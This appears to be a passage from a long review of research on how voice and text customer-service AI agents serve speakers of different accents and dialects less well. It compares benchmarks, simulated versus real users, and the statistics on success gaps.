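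Synthetic voices are another possible explanation. The French accents in *EVA-Bench* come from ready-made voices that native French speakers informally judged realistic, whereas Ray and colleagues' callers have voices generated from written descriptions. A synthesiser that has to produce a thick accent may exaggerate it, or say the wrong letter when spelling a name. *EVA-Bench* would usually catch such an error and rerun the call. Ray and colleagues had no automatic check for this, so the error would be counted against the agent.

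The tasks also differ in how callers identify themselves. Retail callers give an email address, or a name and postcode, while many *EVA-Bench* callers give employee numbers or confirmation codes. An accent may obscure some of these more than others. Overall difficulty is a less likely explanation, because GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed 71% of the retail tasks and 74% of the *EVA-Bench* tasks with ordinary voices.

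Researchers could test several of these explanations by swapping the voices. *EVA-Bench*'s French-accented voices would make the retail calls, and Ray and colleagues' five callers would make the calls in *EVA-Bench*'s scenarios, with the same version of GPT-Realtime-1.5 answering every call. If the loss persisted with the same callers on their new tasks, the tasks would not be the main cause. Researchers could then give all the callers the same mood, pace and sound quality, so that only the accent varied.

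Ideally, each voice would be tested both with and without the accent. *EVA-Bench* didn't do this because ElevenLabs' library doesn't consistently offer the same voice in several accents, so even the paper's cleaner test compares different voices as well as different accents. Using many voices for each accent would reduce the problem. With only two voices per accent, the effect of one hard-to-understand voice can be mistaken for an effect of the accent.

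Some of the data for a first comparison of the callers may already exist. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau-Voice* offers 8,382 individual pass-or-fail results from six systems on Ray and colleagues' tasks. If someone could match these results to the callers, they could check whether the systems did better with the Senegalese man with the French accent than with the man from Dhaka. But with 114 retail tasks shared among five callers, each caller would have only about 23 per run.

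To compare cascades and audio-native models fairly, an experiment would need to give the same language model audio in one version and a transcript in the other, with identical software controlling when it speaks. The two Gemini 3 Flash systems come close to this. Repeating the test with recorded human voices would show whether Scribe's advantage depends on ElevenLabs' synthesiser.

Recordings can't answer an agent's questions, however, so a test of complete calls needs live callers. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, already asks people to hold conversations with pairs of speech-to-speech models. In 15 of its scenarios, such as ordering a takeaway, the model must end with the correct tool call. Recruiting enough participants with each accent would test whether the simulated losses also occur with real people. Real callers may also lose patience sooner than the simulated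 customer, which Ray and colleagues acknowledge is more patient than a real one and has a perfect memory.

### Higher averages and an unmeasured gap

Voice agents have improved quickly since these experiments. In a later update, Ray and colleagues reported that the best score across their 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks rose from 30% in August 2025, for an OpenAI model, to 67% in April 2026, for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0. These scores appear to be for calls with all the difficulties combined, because they describe xAI's latest gain as 29 points and the company's earlier model had scored 38% on such calls. The best text agents score about 85% on the same tasks.

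Artificial Analysis scored the same xAI model much lower, at 52.1%, with OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 at 39.8% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at 37.7%, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. By August 2026, xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 had reached 56.5% and GPT-Realtime-2.1 had reached 45.7%, according to Basenor's company blog post *Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 Hits #1*.

More recent scores may not be comparable with any of these. The Chinese edition of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, now labels its results "τ-Voice 2.0". The two scores for Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 also differ by 15 points, which is more than most of the accent effects in either experiment. Measuring an accent gap therefore requires testing both groups of callers in the same set-up, because comparing one group's score from Sierra with the other's from Artificial Analysis would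 be useless.

Nobody appears to have published accent test results for the newer models, and Ray and colleagues' update discusses the test only for the original three. All the callers in the combined condition come from the group of five, so the rise from 38% to 67% means that xAI's agent now completes far more of these callers' tasks. The new rate is also higher than the earlier model's 51% for American callers on a clear line. But the rate for American callers has probably risen too, and the gap between the man from Dhaka and the man from the Midwest could be as large as before. Measuring the gap would take 228 simulated calls per model, with one run of the retail tasks using American voices and another using accented ones.

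## Speech models that respond to the voice as well as the words

In a cascade, the language model works from the same text whoever is speaking, provided that the recogniser gets every word right. An audio-native model also takes in accent, pitch and pace, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers even if the model recognised every word. Several experiments from 2026 kept the words fixed and varied the voice, and most found that the responses changed. Doing without a transcript may therefore not solve the problem, although the speech-to-speech models in *EVA-Bench* lost almost no accuracy with a French accent.

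### Comprehension questions in 24 voices

In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) tested two commercial speech-to-speech models, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live. A Google speech synthesiser read 120 short texts on everyday subjects in 24 voices, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and four accents. Each voice read each text in four styles, which gave 11,520 trials per model. The models answered a comprehension question about each text, and software compared their answers with the expected wording.

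| Correct answers (%) | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8 | 94.6 |
| Indian English | 91.2 | 92.5 |
| Spanish-accented | 89.6 | 91.2 |
| Mandarin-accented | 88.1 | 89.8 |

The gaps of 5.7 and 4.8 points between the top and bottom rows mean that both models made almost twice as many mistakes with the Mandarin-accented voices as with the American ones. Accuracy also differed by 3.2 points (OpenAI) and 2.5 points (Google) between the best and worst age groups. Shamsaie and Modarressi give only the size of these gaps, not the accuracy for each age group, so their results don't show how much worse an older customer would fare.

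One Google synthesiser produced all the voices, six per accent, so a quirk in how it produces a Mandarin accent could be mistaken for an effect of the accent itself. The gap was slightly wider for OpenAI's model than for Google's, so the cause can't just be that Google's model handles Google's synthesiser badly. The recordings were reasonably clear. After a transcription check, the researchers redid the 3.1% of recordings in which more than 5% of the words came out wrong, and a single wrong word would exceed that limit in most texts of this length. But they didn't ask the two commercial models to transcribe the recordings, so the test can't distinguish words a model failed to recognise from words it recognised but handled badly.

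The researchers also compared their synthetic voices with recordings of real people, but only using open models. Their check on age was weak. Software trained on the synthetic voices placed real speakers within one age band of the right one 83% of the time, but there were only three bands, so a program that always answered "middle-aged" would score 100%.

Shamsaie and Modarressi think the gaps arise because speech models mix up what someone says with who is saying it. An encoder, the part of a model that processes sound, turns each recording into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. Some directions in that space separate one text from another, and others separate one voice from another. Where the two sets of directions overlap, a later stage that tries to extract the meaning picks up some of the voice as well. They measure the overlap, Λ, by averaging the squared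 cosines of the angles between the two sets. It is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they coincide. In a simplified model in which text, voice and style just add up, they prove that

D² ≥ ρ² × δ² × Λ / m

Here D² is the average squared difference in output between two groups of speakers, ρ² is the share of the later stage's attention that goes to the meaning directions, δ is the distance between the two groups' voices, and m is the number of directions in each set. If there is any overlap, some difference between the groups' outputs remains on average.

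Overlap (Λ) ranged from 0.29 to 0.56 in the ten open encoders examined, and had a correlation of 0.93 with the measured differences between groups. Nobody outside OpenAI and Google can measure overlap in the two commercial models, so it is only a plausible explanation of their gaps. Overlap is not unique to audio-native models, since the encoders with the most overlap came from Parakeet and Whisper, two speech recognisers that developers use in cascades.

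The researchers reduced this overlap by adding a small network to another open encoder, WavLM, and training it to keep meaning, voice and style apart. This cut Λ by 72%. On real accented speech, WER then fell from 28.7% to 23.5% for the worst-served group and from 16.1% to 14.9% for the best-served group. Every group improved, whereas some did not when NatWest fine-tuned Parakeet.

### Accurate transcripts and generic advice

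Researchers have to check a model's transcripts as well as its answers to find out whether the voice still matters once the model has the words right. Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) did this with three open models in *The Voice Behind the Words*. They cloned the voices of twelve people, a man and a woman for each of six accents, and used each voice to ask 40 questions, once fluently and once with hesitations, which produced 2,880 answers in total.

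Two of the models, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni, transcribed every accent with a word error rate between 5.8% and 9.1%. Both made the fewest errors with the Eastern European voices. Yet across the three models, these voices tended to get the least helpful answers. When another language model compared pairs of answers to the same question, with no information about who had asked it, the answers to the Eastern European voices won 142 times and lost 192 times.

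Comparisons for respectfulness ended in a tie 88% of the time, so the difference wasn't one of manners. Unhelpful answers were mostly short and generic. Their median length was 269 characters, compared with 517 for good ones, and only 5% contained an outright fault such as garbled text. A generic answer about asking for a pay rise might tell the speaker to prepare well and be confident, without suggesting a figure or how to justify it.

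The evidence that accent caused this is weaker than it first appears. When the judging model scored the answers one at a time, accent had no significant effect. The widest gap, 0.59 points on a five-point scale, was in LFM2-Audio, the model that transcribed badly. It sometimes answered a question when told to transcribe it, so its transcripts can't show whether it understood. Qwen3-Omni's gap was 0.14 points, and only four of its 960 answers scored 1 or 2 for helpfulness.

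Eighteen human raters saw clearer differences, ranking the answers to Eastern European and Chinese voices significantly below those to American voices. But their rankings pool all three models, so LFM2-Audio could be largely responsible for the gap. They also ranked the answers to Indian voices above those to American voices, which doesn't fit a simple bias against foreign accents. Each accent had two speakers, so some of these differences may come from the twelve individual voices rather than their accents.

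*The Cost of Sounding Different* (2026), a University of Washington study, found a similar separation between transcribing speech and responding to it. Four models scored identical scripts spoken in five accents, and they gave lower scores to Chinese and Nigerian accents even though they transcribed the speech accurately. These models were judging the speakers, as an employer's interview software does, rather than acting for them. An accent has much less opportunity to affect the result when an agent only needs a date and a destination from the caller than when a model must give an overall impression of the speaker.

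### What a user can notice

Some of the researchers who cloned the twelve voices also worked on *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues, 2026), which helps to sort these results by separating interaction failure from content-level bias. In an interaction failure, the reply is off-topic, incoherent or cut short, so the speaker can't use it. With content-level bias, the reply is coherent, but its content depends on who asked.

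Users can notice most interaction failures. A fluent answer whose content depends on the user's voice is much harder to catch, because she never hears what the assistant would have told somebody else. Checking the facts may not help her either, since every sentence of the thin advice about a pay rise could be true.

The researchers had 24 people speak to an AI system and hear its answers to their own voice and to a version of their voice converted to another accent or gender. Another 19 listened to recorded conversations. Participants were quick to object to interaction failures. One called it "very rude" that the system had asked a user to repeat a question in English. Some also thought they noticed differences in content. One wrote, "The AI was more gentle because I had a more feminine voice."

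That participant was mistaken about the cause, because the researchers had chosen the answers beforehand and assigned them to voices at random. The feminine voice can't have made the answer gentler. If people misjudge this when they can compare voices directly, a customer who can't compare her own voice with others has little chance of judging it correctly. Whether she complained would therefore be poor evidence of whether the content was unequal. People who took part in the conversations also held the AI less responsible for its answers than people who only listened did.

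Automatic monitoring can also miss differences in service. The researchers measured how closely each answer's text matched the question. LFM2-Audio's answers to the Eastern European woman stayed closer to the topic than its answers to the Eastern European man, but were 18 words shorter on average. A company that monitored only for off-topic replies would have concluded that the woman was getting better service.

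Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE*, found the same pattern of steady refusal rates and shifting content using recordings of real people. They gave twelve audio models the same sentences spoken by different people and asked for things like a short story about an imaginary person or three hobbies the speaker might enjoy. The speaker's gender or accent hardly affected how often a model refused, but it did affect which hobbies the model suggested. One model, DeSTA, suggested cooking and yoga more often to women and hiking and martial arts more often to men.

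Lin and colleagues' measure runs from 0, if a model treats all groups alike, to 100, if the groups' answers have nothing in common. When there are two groups, the score is the percentage of one group's answers that would have to change to match the other's. DeSTA scored 46 for hobbies by gender, the highest figure in the study. Between two groups, a score of 46 means that 54% of the answers overlap, although Lin and colleagues say that answers at this level barely overlap.

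The accent test used recordings of 406 people with six first languages, all reading the same paragraph. The hobbies the models suggested differed significantly by accent in six of the twelve models, and most in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. When the models reviewed the speaker as a job candidate, only DeSTA's answers differed significantly by accent. The hobby task encourages stereotyping because the recording contains nothing about the speaker's interests, so the model has only the voice to go on. Similarly, a customer who asks an agent for a nice hotel leaves the price range and neighbourhood open, while a request for the 9:40 train to Leeds leaves the agent little to fill in.

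Tests with fixed answers may miss such differences. *VoiceBBQ* (2025), which uses multiple-choice questions, found that accent and gender had almost no effect on Qwen2-Audio's answers, though it did find effects in LLaMA-Omni. But when Lin and colleagues asked for stories, Qwen2-Audio had the largest difference by gender of all twelve models. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), also based on multiple-choice questions, found nine models fairly robust to the speaker's demographics but sensitive to the language and the order of the options. These results are reassuring for an agent that only fills in forms, but less informative about one that has to make recommendations.

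### Tool calls in English and six Indian languages

None of these experiments required a model to act. *VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) tested tool calls made from spoken requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Malayalam, and its results favour cascades. The requests used synthesised speech and ranged from a single lookup to a chain of steps, such as finding the user's location and then booking a cab. The table shows how often the arguments in the tool calls were correct, averaged over five kinds of task.

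| Correct arguments (%) | English | Indian languages | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, Llama 3.3 70B (cascade) | 60.6 | 39.2 | 21.4 |
| Whisper, Gemma 3 27B (cascade) | 59.3 | 35.3 | 24.0 |
| Whisper, Qwen3 8B (cascade) | 56.3 | 35.4 | 20.9 |
| Kimi-Audio 7B (audio-native) | 57.6 | 28.2 | 29.4 |

Two other audio-native models did so badly in English, mostly because they got the format of the call wrong, that their results are of little use for comparing languages. Kimi-Audio, by contrast, did slightly better in English than the cascade with a language model of about the same size, so working without a transcript was no handicap in itself. In the Indian languages, Kimi-Audio lost half of its English score, while that cascade lost a little over a third. Between English and the Indian languages, Kimi-Audio's refusals of harmful requests also fell from 52% to 3%, while the cascade's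 fell from 56% to 46%.

The cascades' losses came largely from transcription errors. When Jain and colleagues replaced Whisper's transcripts with the correct text, the share of correct arguments rose by at least 24 percentage points on average in the Indian languages other than Hindi. In most of these languages, a recogniser built for Indian languages recovered roughly 40% to 55% of the loss from transcription errors. A developer can swap the recogniser in a cascade without changing the language model, but would have to retrain an audio-native model or wait for its maker to do so.

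This doesn't settle which design serves accented speakers better. Speaking Tamil is different from speaking English with a Tamil accent, and some of the English requests had no counterpart in the other languages. The test dates from October 2025 and, because of the cost, left out commercial models like those that did well with a French accent in *EVA-Bench*. The languages and accents in a model's training data probably matter more than whether the model produces a transcript.

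With both designs, the mistakes often looked like valid requests. In the simplest tasks in Indian languages, 94% of Kimi-Audio's calls had the right form but only 44% had the right arguments. For the cascade with Llama, the figures were 94% and 54%. So in 40% to 50% of these requests, the software would have received a properly formed command with an error in its arguments.

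## A shopping agent tested with real customers who speak different Englishes

When a customer types her request, the agent can't mishear her or know how she sounds, but it may still serve her worse than somebody else because of what she writes. The simulated phone calls were poorly suited to showing this because a language model wrote the callers' words. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria type requests to a retail agent. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect used mainly by Black Americans. The researchers also ran the tasks with a simulated user instead of people, and the average success rate in those runs did not reveal this gap.

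### Eighteen errands in a chat window

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote the tasks for *τ-bench*, a text-based benchmark from Sierra, the company where most of Ray and colleagues work. In one task, a customer wants to exchange a mechanical keyboard and a smart thermostat she has received for a similar keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google Home. If no clicky keyboard is also full-size and backlit, she wants to exchange only the thermostat. She can't see what is in stock, so the agent has to look it up, discuss the options with her and issue a tool call with the right order, items and payment method. As in Ray and colleagues' calls, the final database has to match the reference copy, and the agent must also have given the customer all the required information.

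To get a mix of easy and hard tasks, Seshadri and colleagues ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, as both agent and customer. They picked three tasks for each possible number of successes from zero to five, 18 in all. GPT-4o was also the agent in every conversation with a person. Each participant got written instructions for four tasks, two from the harder half and two from the easier. They had to make all the requests and invent nothing, but otherwise chat as they normally would. The researchers replaced the customers' names with labels such as "User b63", so the agent couldn't infer race or gender from a name.

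Most groups had about 40 people, but the researchers found only 22 AAVE speakers aged 55 or over.

| Tasks completed (%) | SAE | AAVE | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 49.2 | 41.0 | 8.2 |
| Aged 35–54 | 52.2 | 39.9 | 12.3 |
| Aged 55 and over | 52.1 | 33.4 | 18.7 |
| All ages | 50.6 | 39.4 | 11.2 |

SAE and AAVE speakers might also differ in schooling or in how often they use AI. Seshadri and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that adjusted for age, education, experience with AI, use of AI tools and task difficulty, and allowed for each person having done four tasks. The dialect gap remained highly significant (p < 0.001). After adjustment, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for SAE speakers as for AAVE speakers (coefficient 0.61), compared with about 1.6 times before adjustment. Schooling and familiarity with AI, at least as participants reported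 them, therefore don't explain the gap.

Whether the gap widens with age is less certain. Among those aged 55 and over, the adjusted odds were about 3.5 times as high for SAE speakers, a significant gap (p = 0.001). But the researchers tested for a dialect gap within each age group, not for a difference between the age groups. If every conversation is treated as independent, the margin of error is about 12 points for the 19-point gap among the oldest and about 11 points for the 8-point gap among the youngest, so the true gap could easily be the same at every age.

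In India, Kenya and Nigeria, the researchers recruited only people aged 18 to 34. The agent completed 46.2% of tasks for the Indian participants, 43.5% for the Kenyans and 43.7% for the Nigerians, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant (all p > 0.49). With about 160 conversations per group, a real difference of several points would usually go undetected, so these results aren't evidence that the agent served the groups equally well. The Nigerians were also recruited through personal referrals, while the other participants came mainly from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay.

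### The right action with the wrong details

Argument errors account for most of the difference between the dialects. Seshadri and colleagues count an argument error when the agent takes the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as exchanging a keyboard for the wrong model or sending a refund to the wrong card. One conversation can contain several kinds of error.

| Tasks with each error (%) | SAE | AAVE | Simulated user |
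|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong argument | 25.2 | 39.0 | 32.2 |
| Missing action | 18.5 | 23.0 | 17.8 |
| Extra action | 9.5 | 10.7 | 5.6 |
| Wrong or missing information | 16.2 | 15.5 | 31.4 |

Argument errors were also most common, at 45.8%, among AAVE speakers aged 55 and over, the group with the lowest success rate. Everyone typed, so speech recognition errors didn't cause any of this gap. A voice agent built on the same language model might well make those errors too.

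A wrong argument can easily go unnoticed, because the customer gets a confirmation that looks like any other. As a safeguard, the benchmark's retail policy requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it (*τ²-Bench* (2025), a later version, reproduces the policy in full). The customer can catch an error this way only if she knows the right details. In one conversation that Yao and colleagues describe, a simulated customer wanted a less bright lamp, preferably one that plugs into the wall. The agent recommended the wrong lamp, and the customer approved it without checking its features.

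Even a customer who checks the agent's work may not notice a mistake. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, describe an exchange of wireless earbuds in which the agent offered three blue pairs and marked one as the cheapest. The customer chose it. The agent then listed the old and new item numbers, the prices and a refund of $32.48 to a gift card, and asked for a "yes". The reference answer was a different pair on the same list. The agent's summary accurately described what it was about to do, so reading it carefully wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

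*Lost in Simulation* doesn't report whether participants thought their tasks had succeeded, so it's hard to tell from the paper how often people miss such errors. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did ask participants this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. In their study, 451 people in the United States used a newer agent, GPT-5.2, for the retail tasks and a set of airline tasks. The customers thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures. If all the conversations scored as failures were real failures, customers missed about seven errors in ten, twice the share assumed for the worse-off group in the invented accounting of uncaught errors.

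The true share is probably lower, because the benchmark has known faults in its tasks and scoring, and a customer may be happy with an outcome that differs from the reference copy. People also judged a third of the conversations scored as successes to be failures or only partial successes, so human judgements and benchmark scores often disagree in both directions. Zhou and colleagues don't break these judgements down by user group.

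Participants can also cause argument errors. If a participant asked for her refund on PayPal when her instructions said gift card, the agent would have got the argument wrong even though it did what she asked. The 14-point difference in argument errors therefore mixes requests that the agent misunderstood with requests that participants got wrong.

### An average that fitted only one group

A developer who tested this agent in the usual way would have seen only its results with a simulated user. These averaged 50.0% on the 18 tasks because the researchers had chosen three tasks from each level of difficulty. That is less than a point from the result for SAE speakers and more than ten points above the result for AAVE speakers. The close match may be partly luck, but the developer would have had no reason to suspect that AAVE speakers were doing much worse.

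An average can also match by accident, with errors on easy and hard tasks cancelling out. Seshadri and colleagues therefore compare people with the simulated user separately at each of the six levels of difficulty, using what they call the expected calibration error:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is the success rate with the simulated user, and wᵢ is the share of the people's tasks at that level. An error of zero means the two success rates are equal at every level.

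Suppose there are two difficulty levels with equally many tasks, and the agent completes 20% of the hard tasks and 80% of the easy ones for the simulated user. For one group of people, it completes 30% of the hard tasks and 70% of the easy ones. The average is 50% for both the simulated user and this group, but the calibration error is ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10 points. For another group, the agent completes 20% and 50%. The calibration error is ½ × 0 + ½ × 30 = 15 points, all of it from overestimating how well the agent serves this group.

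The real calibration error was 11.7 points for SAE speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was 13.0 for SAE speakers, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians and 18.9 for both Indians and AAVE speakers. About half of the AAVE speakers' 20.3 points reflects their lower average, because the calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between the two averages if the levels have equal weight. The calibration error is therefore not entirely separate from the success gap.

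The method also exaggerates the error for everyone. The hardest tasks are those the agent failed all five times with the simulated user. Its simulated success rate on them is zero by definition, so every success with a person counts as miscalibration. The agent completed 30.8% of these tasks for American participants, but it would probably have completed some of them for the simulated user too on a sixth attempt. But SAE and AAVE speakers worked from the same pool of tasks, so this flaw can't explain why the error was so much larger for AAVE speakers.

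The simulated user also behaved unlike either group. It used expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of its messages, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions in 18.8%, compared with 9.8%. But SAE and AAVE speakers barely differed from each other on either measure, or in the number and length of their messages, so these measures don't explain why the agent did worse for AAVE speakers.

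Making the simulated user less polite had mixed effects. When Seshadri and colleagues told it to use polite expressions only once or twice per conversation, its calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but rose by 2.4 for SAE speakers. Giving it a nationality worked no better. Indian personas, such as "Ramesh" from Mumbai, lowered the error for Indians by 7.9 points, but Kenyan personas raised the error for Kenyans by 8.6. Developers therefore can't ask the model to play a Kenyan and treat the result as data about Kenyans.

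An agent's success rate also depends on which language model plays the customer. Across all the retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate as an agent rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 replaced the older Sonnet 3.7 as the customer. Kantharuban and Mueller found a much wider range with GPT-5.2 as the agent, which completed 40% of tasks when one of Google's small models played the customer, 70% when one of OpenAI's did, and 61% with real people. They also found that more human-like simulated customers didn't always predict success rates better, so a developer can't judge a simulated customer by how natural it sounds.

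Developers also use simulated users to train agents. An agent that learns from simulated customers who are always polite and forthcoming gets little practice with anyone else. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), which compares simulated users with 10,000 real conversations about coding and writing, warns that the harm falls on the people whose behaviour is missing from the simulation.

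### Failures that annotators blamed on the customer

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and judged who had caused each failure. They blamed the customer for 28 (62.2%), the agent for 11 and both for 5. In 45 failed conversations with the simulated user, matched for difficulty, they blamed the agent for 22 and the simulated user for 18.

There is a good case that the agent isn't always to blame. In one task, the customer's card has $1,131 of credit left and her order costs more than $1,160. She wants to split the payment between two cards. If she can't, she wants to cancel the most expensive item. If that isn't possible either, she wants to switch every item to its cheapest version, and as a last resort to cancel the order. If a participant skips one of these steps, no agent could detect the mistake, because only the participant has the instructions. Real customers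 know what they want without reading instructions, so some of these failures wouldn't happen in a real shop.

Vague, forgetful or hasty customers are ordinary, and a shop that deploys an agent has to expect them. After their simulated customer approved the wrong lamp, Yao and colleagues wrote that real users also vary in skill and knowledge, and that one can argue "the onus is on the agents to handle diverse users". The agent is also better placed to prevent many mistakes, because it can see the stock and the shop's rules, and can ask which of two water bottles the customer means before it exchanges either.

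An experiment with a newer agent, GPT-5.4, supports this side. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for simulated personalities that made the agent fail more often. They discarded any conversation in which the simulated customer changed the goal or got essential facts wrong, so the tasks remained solvable. The agent's success rate still fell from 78.4% to 71.6% in retail and from 81.5% to 56.2% in telecom support. Typical customers would probably cause smaller losses, because the researchers were looking for the most difficult personalities. But a more cooperative customer with the same goal would often have succeeded, so these failures came from how the agent handled awkward customers.

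Their condition suggests a fair way to assign blame. If the customer kept to her goal and would have correctly answered a sensible question, the agent is responsible for the failure, even if she worded her request clumsily. By this standard, the approved lamp is the agent's failure, and a forgotten step in the credit-card task is the participant's. *Lost in Simulation* doesn't report how many of the 28 failures this standard would reassign from one party to the other.

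A better agent might prevent many of the failures that look like the customer's fault. Kantharuban and Mueller labelled the failures in human conversations with GPT-5.2 and attributed only 21% to the customer. Customers' mistakes would then have caused about 8% of all those conversations to fail, compared with roughly a third of the American participants' conversations with GPT-4o, if the sample of 45 is representative. The newer agent may have prevented such failures by asking better questions. But the tasks, customers and labelling rules were different, and a language model did much of Kantharuban and Mueller's labelling. To find out, one team would have to label both sets of conversations by the same rules.

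Until then, developers should count failures in an agent's score even when an annotator blamed the customer. In Kantharuban and Mueller's data, removing the failures attributed to customers or to the test environment raises success from 61% to 75%. If annotators blamed AAVE speakers more often than SAE speakers, removing those failures would shrink or erase the measured gap, although just as many AAVE speakers would still have the wrong keyboard. Seshadri and colleagues don't break down their 45 failures by dialect, so it's unknown whether annotators blamed one group more often.

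### Other explanations for the gap

Dialect may not explain the whole gap. American participants chose the description that best fitted their everyday English, and the researchers kept only white people who chose mostly SAE and Black people who chose mostly AAVE, leaving out everyone who reported a mixture. Race and dialect therefore coincide completely, and any other difference between the two groups that the statistical model didn't cover, such as income or whether people typed on a phone, could have contributed. Including Black participants who mostly use SAE would have helped to separate race from dialect.

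The agent knew nothing about the participants except what they typed, so the cause must lie in their messages. GPT-4o may have misread AAVE grammar or vocabulary, which would be a fault in the agent. AAVE speakers may also have found it harder to turn the instructions into requests, because the instructions are in standard English and full of conditions. That would be a flaw in the experiment's design, and the adjustment for education only partly deals with it.

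People who speak AAVE at home may also switch to standard English when they write to a shop. Seshadri and colleagues don't report how often AAVE features appeared in the messages. If those features were rare, the agent's trouble with AAVE can't explain much of the gap. Experiments that rewrite a fixed request in several dialects can isolate the effect of wording, but they leave out the other things real customers do differently.

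GPT-4o is also old. Seshadri and colleagues chose it because it came out before the benchmark, so the tasks can't have been in its training data, which they couldn't assume of newer models. Simulated users can still be misleading with a newer agent. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of tasks for people and up to 77.8% for simulated users. But these results don't show whether the dialect gap has narrowed. Only 12% of the participants were Black, or about 54 people, most of whom can have had only one conversation each. Even if all of them spoke AAVE, an 11-point gap could easily be due to chance in a sample that small.

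## Email agents given the same request in different dialects

The two groups in the shopping experiment may have differed in what they asked for as well as in how they worded it. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) ruled out differences in content by giving email agents the same requests in several wordings. Their main agent answered fewer questions correctly when the requests had the grammar of Indian, Nigerian, Black South African or Colloquial Singapore English, and in some tests it also completed fewer tasks.

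A program creates the dialect versions by applying grammatical features documented by linguists to requests in standard American English. It first hides usernames, addresses, times and event names, then restores them unchanged. Each version must keep every number and contain at least two documented features of the dialect, and a language model checks that the task is unchanged. A language model also wrote the style versions, making the requests indirect, formal, casual, rambling, emotional or ungrammatical, or rewording them plainly as a control. Two of the researchers checked 120 rewrites by hand, but all of these were style versions.

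The requests come from three benchmarks. One of them, EnronQA, has questions about old emails from the energy company Enron. A search program picks five emails from one person's inbox, and the model answers from those. Chen and colleagues used 400 questions and scored the search separately by checking whether the right email was among the five.

In the other two benchmarks, the agent has to act. *ToolTalk* (Farn and Shin, 2023) contains conversations that require several tools for tasks such as sending a message and changing a calendar. Chen and colleagues used the 50 hard ones, in which an agent succeeds only if it makes every required tool call and takes no wrong action. They also used 90 email tasks from *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office. An agent passes if it leaves the office's databases in the correct final state. Chen and colleagues also counted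 the tasks in which the agent made no tool call and those in which it made an unwanted change.

### Losses by dialect

The table shows how far each dialect lowered the scores of the main model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra. The model scored 92.8% on EnronQA, 52.7% on ToolTalk and 90.7% on WorkBench when given the requests in their original wording.

| Loss (percentage points) | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
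|---|---|---|---|
| Indian English | 3.9 | 14.7 | 1.9 |
| Colloquial Singapore English | 2.6 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| Black South African English | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Nigerian English | 2.7 | 6.8 | 0.4 |

On EnronQA, wrong answers rose by more than half with Indian English, from 7.3% to 11.3%. All four EnronQA losses are statistically significant, as are the Indian and Singaporean losses on ToolTalk and the Singaporean loss on WorkBench. Only the Indian English losses on EnronQA and ToolTalk would remain significant after a standard correction for running twelve tests. The ToolTalk figures are rough because they come from only 50 conversations, and the true loss for Indian English there could be anywhere from 5 to 25 points.

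The harm depends on the model as well as the dialect. Black South African English did not lower gpt-5.6-terra's score on ToolTalk, but it lowered the smaller gpt-5.4-mini's by 18 points. Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese model, had no significant dialect loss on either of the two benchmarks where it was tested, but it completed only about a third of the ToolTalk conversations in Indian English, while gpt-5.6-terra completed 38%. As with Google's agent in the simulated phone calls, the model with the smaller gap served Indian English users worse.

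### From the search to the forwarded email

A dialect could cause a wrong answer by leading the search to the wrong emails or by confusing the model once it has the right one. Averaged over the four dialects, EnronQA accuracy fell by 3.0 points, while the share of questions for which the search found the right email fell by 0.9 points. Even if each of these additional search failures caused a wrong answer, about 70% of the drop in accuracy would have arisen later, when the model read the question and the emails. Giving the model the correct email with every wording of the question would test this more directly than comparing these averages.

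Rambling requests failed at a different stage, the email search. They cut accuracy by 26 points when the agent used BM25, a search program that matches words, because the padding pushed the right email out of the top five results. The drop was only 3 points with SPLADE, the newer program used for the dialect results. Switching search programs could therefore fix most of that problem, but it would do little for dialect speakers. A bigger language model may not help either. *Out of Style* (2025), which varied formality, politeness and grammar in similar question-answering systems, found losses in both searching and answering that larger models did not consistently reduce.

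Chen and colleagues trace one EnronQA question through the system in plain, indirect and dialect wordings. The search ranked the right email first all three times, but the model answered only the plain and dialect versions correctly. Among questions the model had previously answered correctly, dialect wordings led to wrong answers for 5.4% of those that asked two things at once and 3.1% of simple ones.

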